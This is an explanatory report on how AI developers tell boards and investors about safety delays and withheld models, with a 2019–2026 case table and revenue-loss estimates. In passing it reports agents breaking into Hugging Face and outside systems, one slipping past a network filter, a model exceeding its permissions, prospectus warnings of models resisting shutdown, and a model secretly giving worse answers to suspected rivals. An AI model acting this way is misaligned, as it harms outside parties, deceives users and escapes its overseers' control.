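# How AI developers tell their boards and investors about safety delays and withheld capabilities

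## Who decides on a release, and who hears about it

Companies that develop large AI models sometimes hold a model back, restrict who may use it, or stop training it because of what their safety tests found. These decisions cost money, because a model that customers cannot buy earns nothing and the developer still has to pay for the chips that trained it. The directors who supervise the company and the investors who own it have reasons to want to know about these decisions, but they depend on the managers who made them for most of what they learn.

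Developers write their own rules about which models are safe to release, largely as voluntary commitments. Company law and securities law set out what managers owe to directors and what a company owes to its investors. Most of that law was written decades before the first language models.

### From training to sale

A developer trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Staff test the model during training and again at the end, measuring how well it does useful work and what harm it could do or help someone else do. For example, they check whether it gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a company's network.

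The next step depends on the developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, calls for three safeguards on a model that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These are filters that screen for dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and covers legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other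 developers don't.

OpenAI has published its decision process step by step, which makes it a useful example. Suppose OpenAI is training a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes.

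OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold in training, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This is the earliest point at which a finding can halt the project. Outsiders are probably also least likely to notice a halt at this stage, since companies have seldom told anyone when a training run is due to end.

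If the model reaches only High, training can continue, but OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing it further, or protecting it better. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The release date can slip if the group asks for more tests or leadership is not satisfied. Under the framework, whether safeguards are sufficient is largely a matter of judgement, and management makes that judgement first.

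A model that clears this review may still go on sale in a reduced form. Developers sell access through chat subscriptions, a programming interface that other companies pay to use, and cloud providers. They can block some uses on all of these routes or admit only vetted customers. Testing also continues after launch. OpenAI (2025) described how its staff monitor usage, act against policy violations and pass what they learn back to the safety teams. Paying customers will notice if a finding at this stage leads the developer to narrow access or withdraw the model.

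### Directors and managers

A board of directors is a small group legally responsible for overseeing a company. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the largest commitments, and supervises the managers who run the business. Those managers set release dates, sign contracts with customers and, at OpenAI, make the final decision on whether a model is released. Most directors have careers elsewhere and meet a few times a year, so what they know about a model is mostly what managers have shown them.

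OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions on model releases, in May 2024. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, the company promised that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The four members named in the update were a professor of machine learning as chair, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. People with these backgrounds can ask good questions about test results, but they depend on others to show them the results.

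Some executives also sit on the board. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, its president, chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk is both chairman and chief executive of SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI. A director who also manages the company will usually know of a delay from the day it starts, while outside directors wait for a briefing. A statement that "the board knew" can therefore mean that every director knew or that only the executives on the board did.

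Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of such a company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

### Private investors and public shareholders

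An investor here is a person or organization that puts money into a company in return for a share of its ownership. Investors in a private company are mostly funds, large corporations, founders and staff, and the general public cannot simply buy shares. Outside investors typically buy their shares in funding rounds. Before a round, the company gives prospective investors access to a data room, an online store of confidential documents. Large investors can also negotiate for regular reports afterwards. How much an investor learns about a delayed model depends on what they asked for and what the company agreed to give, so two investors in the same company may know different things.

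Some of these investors are also suppliers or rivals. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic early on and provided the cloud computing for its Claude models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*, 2026). Google also trains competing models. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give such an investor the details of a model that failed its tests.

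Anyone can trade a listed company's shares on a stock exchange. Ordinary shareholders can read everything the company has to publish, but they have no access to a data room or private meetings with the finance chief. According to TPR's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), listing brings mandatory quarterly and annual reports, which expose a company to scrutiny that private AI companies had not faced.

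Most of the large American developers were publicly listed by December 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta had been listed for years. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, maker of the Grok models, earlier in the year, listed on 12 June, as KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) reported. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). AI models are nearly all of Anthropic's business. The other four companies' results also include businesses such as advertising, office software or satellite internet, so the effect of a late model may not be visible in their totals.

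OpenAI is still private. In June it filed preliminary listing papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The filing is confidential, so the public cannot read it. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him as calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety". By 1 December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

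### The channels

Directors and investors can learn of a delay through seven main routes. The routes differ in who can see the news and who is accountable if it is wrong.

| Channel | Who can see it | Who answers for its accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper or briefing to the board | Directors and the staff who prepare it | The managers who present it, to the board |
| Letter or data room for private investors | Investors and would-be investors, usually under a duty of confidence | The company, under its contracts and the law against securities fraud |
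| Prospectus | Anyone, once the company files it publicly | The company, its directors, the officers who sign the filing, and the banks that sell the shares |
| Annual and quarterly reports | Anyone | The company, and its chief executive and finance chief, who certify each report |
| Earnings call | Anyone who listens or reads a transcript | The company and the executives who speak |
| Company blog post or safety report | Anyone | The company, though no officer has to certify the text |
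| Press report | Anyone with access to the outlet | The outlet for its reporting; an unnamed source answers to nobody in public |

An earnings call is a phone or web conference in which executives of a listed company present the latest results and take questions, mostly from analysts at banks and funds. It is the only public channel on the list where outsiders can regularly ask about a delayed model and hear an executive reply. Private companies are not required to hold earnings calls.

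Investors can also learn about safety from company publications that seem to be written for researchers and customers. Anthropic, for example, publishes Risk Reports under its scaling policy, which assess how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. It removes some sensitive details before publication and aims to have outside experts review the reports. An investor can learn more about a model's safety from such a report than from financial accounts, but the company chooses much of what the report includes.

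The prospectus is the most formal of these documents, and it changes hands several times before the public sees it. A company files it with the SEC before selling shares to the public, on a form called the S-1 for a first listing by an American company. Much of it consists of risk factors, passages that warn investors of things that could harm the business. Anthropic's first public version included warnings that its models might try to "resist shutdown" or conceal information, according to The Straits Times.

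SEC staff received Anthropic's draft prospectus months before the public could read it. Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted the draft confidentially. SEC staff reviewing such a draft may ask the company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains. Anthropic submitted five confidential amendments before filing publicly on 26 October, then filed another amendment on 2 November. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading opened the next morning.

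The SEC reviews the prospectus but does not guarantee its accuracy. The cover carries a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. If Anthropic had described a delayed model wrongly, the company and the people who signed the filing would be responsible.

Investors had the draft IPO filing before the public did, and journalists also obtained it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 80 of the 261 pages in the circulating version dealt with risks. Anthropic also gave some financial details at an investor event shortly before the public filing, and The Straits Times reports that some investors changed their estimates of the company's value afterwards. Those details were financial, but news of a paused training run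 would spread in the same order, with managers hearing first, then perhaps directors and chosen investors, then reporters, and ordinary buyers of shares last.

Anthropic put up a public web page for the offering, with a letter from the founders, financial highlights and a video of the roadshow, the presentation that managers give to prospective buyers. One of the video's eleven chapters is on frontier and safety research. Anthropic's shareholders should get their first annual report in 2027, and until then the prospectus is the fullest formal account they have.

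OpenAI, by contrast, has no public prospectus, annual report or earnings call while it stays private. Information about it comes through its board papers, its dealings with private investors, whatever it chooses to publish, and the press, so much of what outsiders know about its business comes from interviews and leaks. Altman discussed the postponed listing on a Fortune podcast. A newspaper reported the forecast OpenAI gave investors, which put revenue at $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. When sales fell behind plan this autumn, the public learned of it from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose story appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One of them said November's annualised revenue was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Outsiders cannot check that figure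 because OpenAI has not published the outlook.

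## What counts as a safety-motivated delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. A developer that releases a finished model late loses sales from the first day, while one that starts training late still has its current products to sell and may recover some of the time in the later stages of training and testing. Some of the coverage missed this difference. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the later training date and a pause in the release as one event.

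### Six forms of holding back

The simplest form is a postponed release, in which the developer has a model that is ready or nearly ready but puts it on sale later than planned. Amodei announced one alongside the training delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

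In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, each wider than the last. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing a small version in February and the full version in November.

Under restricted access, a developer admits only some customers or allows only some uses, and doesn't commit to widening access later. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and let only around 40 organizations use it, for defensive security work. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) described the programme, Project Glasswing, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco.

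A developer can also sell a model widely but restrict what it will answer. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these two Anthropic products are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Developers loosen such restrictions gradually, so it is hard to say when one ends. In September, Anthropic updated both product lines after customers complained about refusals. It said its safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

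Some restrictions apply only to a developer's internal use of a model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that aims to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

Withholding means keeping a model from all outside customers and setting no release date. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

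"Pausing training" can mean stopping a run or postponing its start. Press reports tend to treat the two as the same. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* opens with Anthropic pausing the training of its next flagship model for more than a month. According to the same story, the prospectus described a delay to pre-training, the first stage of training. A developer that interrupts a run may leave expensive chips idle, whereas one that postpones a run can use the chips for other work.

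The last form is refused business, in which the developer of a model already on the market turns down a customer, a contract or a use. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude in February 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also turned away Chinese-controlled firms, and that Amodei cited this decision in October when he defended the company's record.

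Postponed releases and paused training count as safety-motivated delays if a safety finding caused them. Restricted access and withholding are forms of capability restraint, which means not building a capability, not releasing it or limiting access to it for safety reasons. Refusing business is a costly deployment choice. A staged release is a delay for the people who get access later. The category that fits a decision can also change over time. Mythos Preview looked like restricted access in April, but it looked more like a postponed release by June, when the public could buy a model of the same class.

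### The counterfactual test

A delay is safety-motivated if the developer would have released the model, gone ahead with the training run, or signed the contract sooner without a safety finding. Models are also delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips, a feature that doesn't work, or a rival's launch that changes the plan.

The answer is a length of time as well as a yes or no. Let S be the date on which the safeguards satisfy the developer, and O the date on which everything else is ready. The model goes on sale on whichever date is later, so the delay that safety caused is

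max(0, S − O).

Suppose a developer has a model's safeguards ready in June and everything else ready in May. The safeguards delayed the release by one month. If instead the chips needed to run the model don't arrive until July, the safeguards caused no delay, because the model would have come out in July anyway. The developer may still have been sincerely worried about safety and willing to wait.

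Outsiders see the release date but rarely S or O. Developers sometimes publish information about S because they like to explain what their safeguards do. They have less reason to publish O, which would give competitors information about their computing capacity and product plans. A developer may also have had less choice than it seemed to. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but says that at other times circumstances force its decision "in ways that are not obvious".

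The term "safety finding" also needs a definition. Bad test results and incidents count. An assessment that the company's own protections fall short should count too, or the definition would exclude a developer that acts before anything goes wrong. Protection against theft is a mixed case. A thief who copies a model's weights, its internal numbers, can run it without safeguards, which endangers the public. But the weights are also the company's most valuable property, so a developer with no concern for public safety would still want to guard them.

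### The record from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because it worried that people could misuse the model to generate convincing fake text. The company had published its previous model in full, so it would probably have done the same with GPT-2 without that worry.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company decided to use the model for safety research ahead of public deployment, and began deploying it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. The company was worried about speeding up the whole field and doesn't mention a dangerous test result, so the episode fits capability restraint better than safety-motivated delay. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says the company spent more than six months after GPT-4's training ended making the model safer and more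 aligned before releasing it in March 2023.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July, a group of its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the two-week pause covered the training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

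The second pause came a month later. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got round a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied the pause to different incidents from the summer. OpenAI has since released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*), so the pause had presumably ended or narrowed by late November.

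Anthropic's equivalent also followed break-ins. Four of its models reached live outside systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's account of the prospectus. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organization's system and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had already announced both steps on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

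Meta's case has the least evidence behind it. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. KTVU lists an August incident in which Muse broke into another company during a test, but nothing public connects it to the delay.

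"Unknown" in the table means that the company statements and press accounts discussed here do not settle the point. A board may well have heard of a decision marked "unknown".

| What the developer held back | When it decided | When and how outsiders learned | Stated reason | Cost the company gave | Did the board or investors hear first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: full version of GPT-2 | By February 2019 | February 2019, company announcement | Misuse to generate fake text | Unknown | Unknown |
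| Anthropic: public release of the first Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023, company post | Safety research first; avoid speeding up the field | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: GPT-4, for over six months | 2022 | 2023, company posts | Making the model safer and more aligned | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: unrestricted military use of Claude | By late February 2026 | Late February, Defense Secretary's public statement | Objection to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk | Unknown |
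| Anthropic: general access to Mythos Preview | Between February and April 2026 | March, leaked drafts; 7 April, company announcement | Safeguards against cyber misuse not ready | A "significant chunk" of a lead of several months | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Fable and Mythos, worldwide | 12 June 2026 | June, when the models went offline | Government order | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | After the July break-in | 18 August, company announcement | Hugging Face break-in | Unknown | Unknown |
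| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and some cyber tests | Summer 2026 | 31 August, company post | Models reached outside systems during tests | No figure | Unknown |
| OpenAI: strongest cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra | By 1 September 2026 | 1 September, company announcement | Model reached the "critical" cyber threshold | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta: a Muse model | Unknown | September, Zuckerberg's remarks | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown |
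| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | After 20 September 2026 | By 25 September, company report | Agent got past a network filter | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | 28 September, Wall Street Journal report | Model exceeded its authority in tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: start of pre-training for its next model | By 26 October 2026 | 26 October, prospectus; 30 November, Amodei's essay | Security of the weights; the essay adds alignment | Possible loss of revenue and ground to rivals; no figure | Investors could read it in the prospectus five weeks before the essay; directors answer for that document |
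| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Unknown | 30 November, Amodei's essay | Safety measures need to keep pace | "Costly delays"; no figure | Unknown |

The last column has only one filled cell, and that cell depends on reading the prospectus and the essay as describing the same delay, as Tech Trenches does. The dates fit this reading, since a company that filed in late October and had "recently" put off a run by "more than a month" could well have been describing a run that was due to start in November.

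### Mythos Preview and the shortage of chips

Anthropic said when it announced Mythos Preview that the model was too risky for general release. According to eido-askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), it repeated later in the spring that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to release models of that class broadly. Amodei did not disclose how long the wait had been until October, when he replied to a critic on X. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report on that reply, Anthropic had trained the model by February and limited access to a few partners until its cybersecurity safeguards were ready in June.

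Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, offered a second explanation in April. He told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve Mythos at scale, because Anthropic had implied that the model was many times larger than its previous top model. Early estimates put the price at about five times that of the earlier model. In the notation above, Whaling was arguing that O was late. He had no inside figures, and neither the model's size nor Anthropic's spare capacity was public.

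How Anthropic chose its users is some evidence that a shortage of chips wasn't its only reason for limiting access. A company with too few chips can still sell the capacity it has to whoever pays most. Anthropic instead picked organizations for their role in defending important software, and it offered to cover the first $100 million of their costs. A shortage would explain why the group was small, but not why Anthropic chose defenders. The choice could also have been good marketing. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, described the project to Nolan as strong brand-building.

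Anthropic's later expansion of access is consistent with an earlier delay caused by unfinished safeguards, a shortage of chips, or both. By June, Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 vetted organizations, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's governance. On 9 June the company began selling Claude Fable 5, the first widely available model of the Mythos class.

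The restriction passes the test because a safety concern plainly shaped who could use the model. The four months are harder to accept as a measure of the delay. A developer needs weeks or months after training to test a model and build a product around it, even if the tests find no problems, so O was almost certainly later than February, and later still if Whaling was right.

### A government order and a hidden safeguard

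On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone within hours. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a report that someone had got round Fable's safeguards prompted the order, after Amazon's chief executive took the report to the White House.

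This case fails the test because Anthropic was already selling the model and stopped because the government ordered it to. Anthropic did choose how to comply, and a company with better user records might have kept some users online, but Anthropic didn't stop because of a safety finding of its own. The weeks offline shouldn't be added to the four months that Amodei counts as a sacrifice.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* proposes a stricter standard, which it calls a governed pause. The pause must apply to building the next model rather than withdrawing the last one, take effect before release, and follow a rule the company accepted in advance. The June suspension meets none of these conditions. The standard is too narrow for a list of safety-motivated delays, because it would exclude a developer that found an unexpected danger and stopped without a rule requiring it to. It is useful for separating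 delays that a rule required from those that managers chose, which make up most of the cases in the table.

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. When the model classified someone as using it to build a rival's frontier system, it gave them worse answers without notifying them. Researchers found the restriction within hours in the fine print of the model's 319-page safety document. About a day later, Anthropic made the restriction visible and apologized, but did not remove it. Anthropic can describe this as a safety measure because it has long argued that it would rather lead the field than leave the lead to developers it trusts less. But a company that wanted only to slow its competitors would do the same thing, so outsiders can't tell which motive was enough on its own.

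### GPT-6.1 Astra as a faulty product

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and OpenAI shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to KTVU, OpenAI had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour.

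An agent that exceeds its permissions is both dangerous and a bad product. A business that asks an agent to tidy up a database doesn't want it logging in to the payroll system. A developer that cared only about revenue might therefore have held back the same model because of the same test results. One could call the decision ordinary quality control and leave the case off the list.

A definition that admitted only dangers customers don't mind would be too narrow. Many safety faults are also product faults, so it would exclude most of what safety teams find. A delay counts as safety-motivated if a safety finding caused it. OpenAI's delay qualifies because the company had set a release month before the finding and decided to withdraw after it, and no other obstacle was reported. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety, because customers would also have punished a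 release. Whether OpenAI had to tell its investors is a separate legal question.

The wait was also shorter than "shelved" suggests. Astra 6.2 came out before the end of November, so customers waited less than two months past the planned date for a newer Astra.

### Anthropic's next model

The November delay has the most documentation, but its main fact remains unverified. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Nolan reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.

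Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what Anthropic says it is doing with the time: new, tightly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, fixes for more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Moving that many people, some of them senior leaders of the teams that build the models, would be hard to fake in front of the company's own staff. But the clusters also show why the test is difficult. If they had run late for ordinary construction reasons, training would also have slipped to January.

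Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Amodei can also extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and the company alone decides what would satisfy it. Tech Trenches nonetheless accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right. The prospectus makes it likely that a delay happened and that security was a real reason for it, though it can't establish that security was the only reason.

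The delay also did not interrupt sales. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The separate hold on general release could affect customers sooner. thezvi notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed work inside Anthropic with an internal model one generation newer than Mythos 5.2, which is some outside evidence that Anthropic has a model to hold back. It is not public whether the hold covers that model or when the model would otherwise have gone on sale.

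Delaying one run also doesn't commit a company to delaying the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the prospectus as ruling out Anthropic slowing frontier development on its own, yet the prospectus also disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen on its own. The two are compatible if Anthropic decides on each delay separately, without committing to a general policy.

### Which cases pass

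Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best-supported case in the table because the other party confirmed it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model. Hegseth had no reason to make Anthropic look principled. The company lost a $200 million contract it could have kept by agreeing. The objection to mass surveillance is about civil liberties as much as safety, so the case qualifies as a costly deployment choice if "safety" includes harm a customer causes on purpose.

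OpenAI's two training pauses also qualify. Each followed an incident that would have worried any developer, and each stopped work that was under way or planned. Anthropic's paused training environments qualify for the same reason, though outsiders can't tell whether the pauses delayed a model's release at either company. GPT-2 qualifies because of OpenAI's past practice. The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities probably qualify too. OpenAI sold the rest of the model broadly and let only trusted testers use the capabilities that had crossed its published threshold, so a general chip shortage wouldn't explain the limits well.

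Anthropic's delay of a training run probably counts as safety-motivated, but the only evidence of how long the delay lasted is the company's own statement. The same is true of its hold on general release, for which less detail is available.

Three cases can't be judged from outside. Meta hasn't given Muse's original release date, the length of the delay or any finding behind it. OpenAI spent six months on work that made GPT-4 both safer and a better product, and it hasn't published the date on which it would otherwise have released the model. Anthropic was about a year old at the time of the first Claude, and it isn't clear that it had a product it could have sold in 2022. Of the fourteen cases, only the June suspension clearly fails. That count probably makes developers look better than they should, because the table can include only delays that somebody chose to describe as a matter of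 safety or that a reporter uncovered.

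## What restraint costs

Of the fourteen cases, only Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms came with an estimate of the cost in dollars. A full account of what a delay costs would have five parts. The developer earns revenue later, and meanwhile it keeps paying for computing power under contract. Customers may move to a rival. Safety staff and testing cost money. The developer may also get a lower price when it next sells shares, privately or on the stock market.

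Outsiders can roughly estimate the postponed revenue if a company publishes its growth, and they can find most of a listed company's computing contracts in its filings. They have only fragmentary information about the other three parts. Anthropic is the easiest developer to use as an example because its prospectus made its finances public this autumn.

### Three months without growth

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion on 30 September to about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to National Law Review.

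Suppose a safety finding held back a new model for three months from the end of October, and suppose all growth stopped until the model came out. Without the delay, run-rate revenue would have kept rising by $10 billion a month, from $81 billion to $111 billion. With the delay it stays at $81 billion. The gap grows steadily from zero to $30 billion a year, so it averages $15 billion a year over the three months. The revenue lost in that quarter is

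$15 billion ÷ 4 = $3.75 billion.

If growth then resumes at its old pace, the gap stays at $30 billion a year and costs another $7.5 billion every quarter. Anthropic can close it only by growing faster than before, and the time that takes can matter more than the length of the delay. If customers had been waiting for the model and growth doubled to $20 billion a month, the gap would close in three months and the total loss would be $7.5 billion. If the gap instead lasted a full year after the launch, the total would be $33.75 billion.

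These figures are an upper bound on the growth Anthropic would miss at October's pace. They could be too low if existing customers left, or if growth would have compounded at October's 14 percent a month instead of adding a flat $10 billion. They could be too high because October, the first full month after the release of Opus 5.5, may have been unusually good. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, which is equivalent to the annual run rate growing by about $7.2 billion a month.

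| Growth without the delay | Share of growth lost | Gap after three months, per year | Revenue lost in the three months | Further loss per quarter while that gap lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 percent a month, compounding | All | $39 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| $10 billion a month | All | $30 billion | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $10 billion a month | Half | $15 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.75 billion |
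| $7.2 billion a month | All | $21.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $7.2 billion a month | Half | $10.8 billion | $1.35 billion | $2.7 billion |

Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, Reuters reporters Wang and Soni reported in September. There is some support for this in the third quarter, when growth slowed. The slowdown was largely due, according to thezvi, to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's.

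But revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in that weak quarter, against $6.9 billion in the strong one before it. This suggests that a good part of the growth would survive a three-month gap between models, though it isn't a clean test because Anthropic did release models during the quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. In that case, growth would have slowed anyway, and a delay would cost less than any row of the table suggests.

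Lost revenue is also more than lost profit, since Anthropic would owe less in fees to the partners that resell its models. The difference matters because the company is close to breaking even. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), calculated that about 4 percent more revenue would have eliminated its operating deficit for the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.3 billion, much less than the $3.75 billion in the example.

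The same calculation is rougher for OpenAI because it doesn't publish monthly growth. Its run-rate revenue was near $50 billion this autumn, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Its forecast to investors has revenue growing by $70 billion between 2026 and 2027, which implies that run-rate revenue would rise by an average of about $5.8 billion a month. Three months without growth would then cost OpenAI about $2.2 billion in revenue. That estimate may be too high, because OpenAI was behind its own plan by November.

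All of this applies to a model that is ready to sell, but not yet to one late in training, such as the one Anthropic is training now.

### Computing bills that fall due anyway

In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September. The total excludes possible payments under deals with no fixed amount, which Anthropic estimates at $150 billion to $175 billion.

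Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the chips. For example, it must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters report on the September draft, reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of the $518 billion then disclosed, or had to pay it regardless of use.

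Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic can leave its deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft only in narrow cases such as a default or an uncured breach. The main exception is a contract with SpaceX's AI business for Nvidia chips, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

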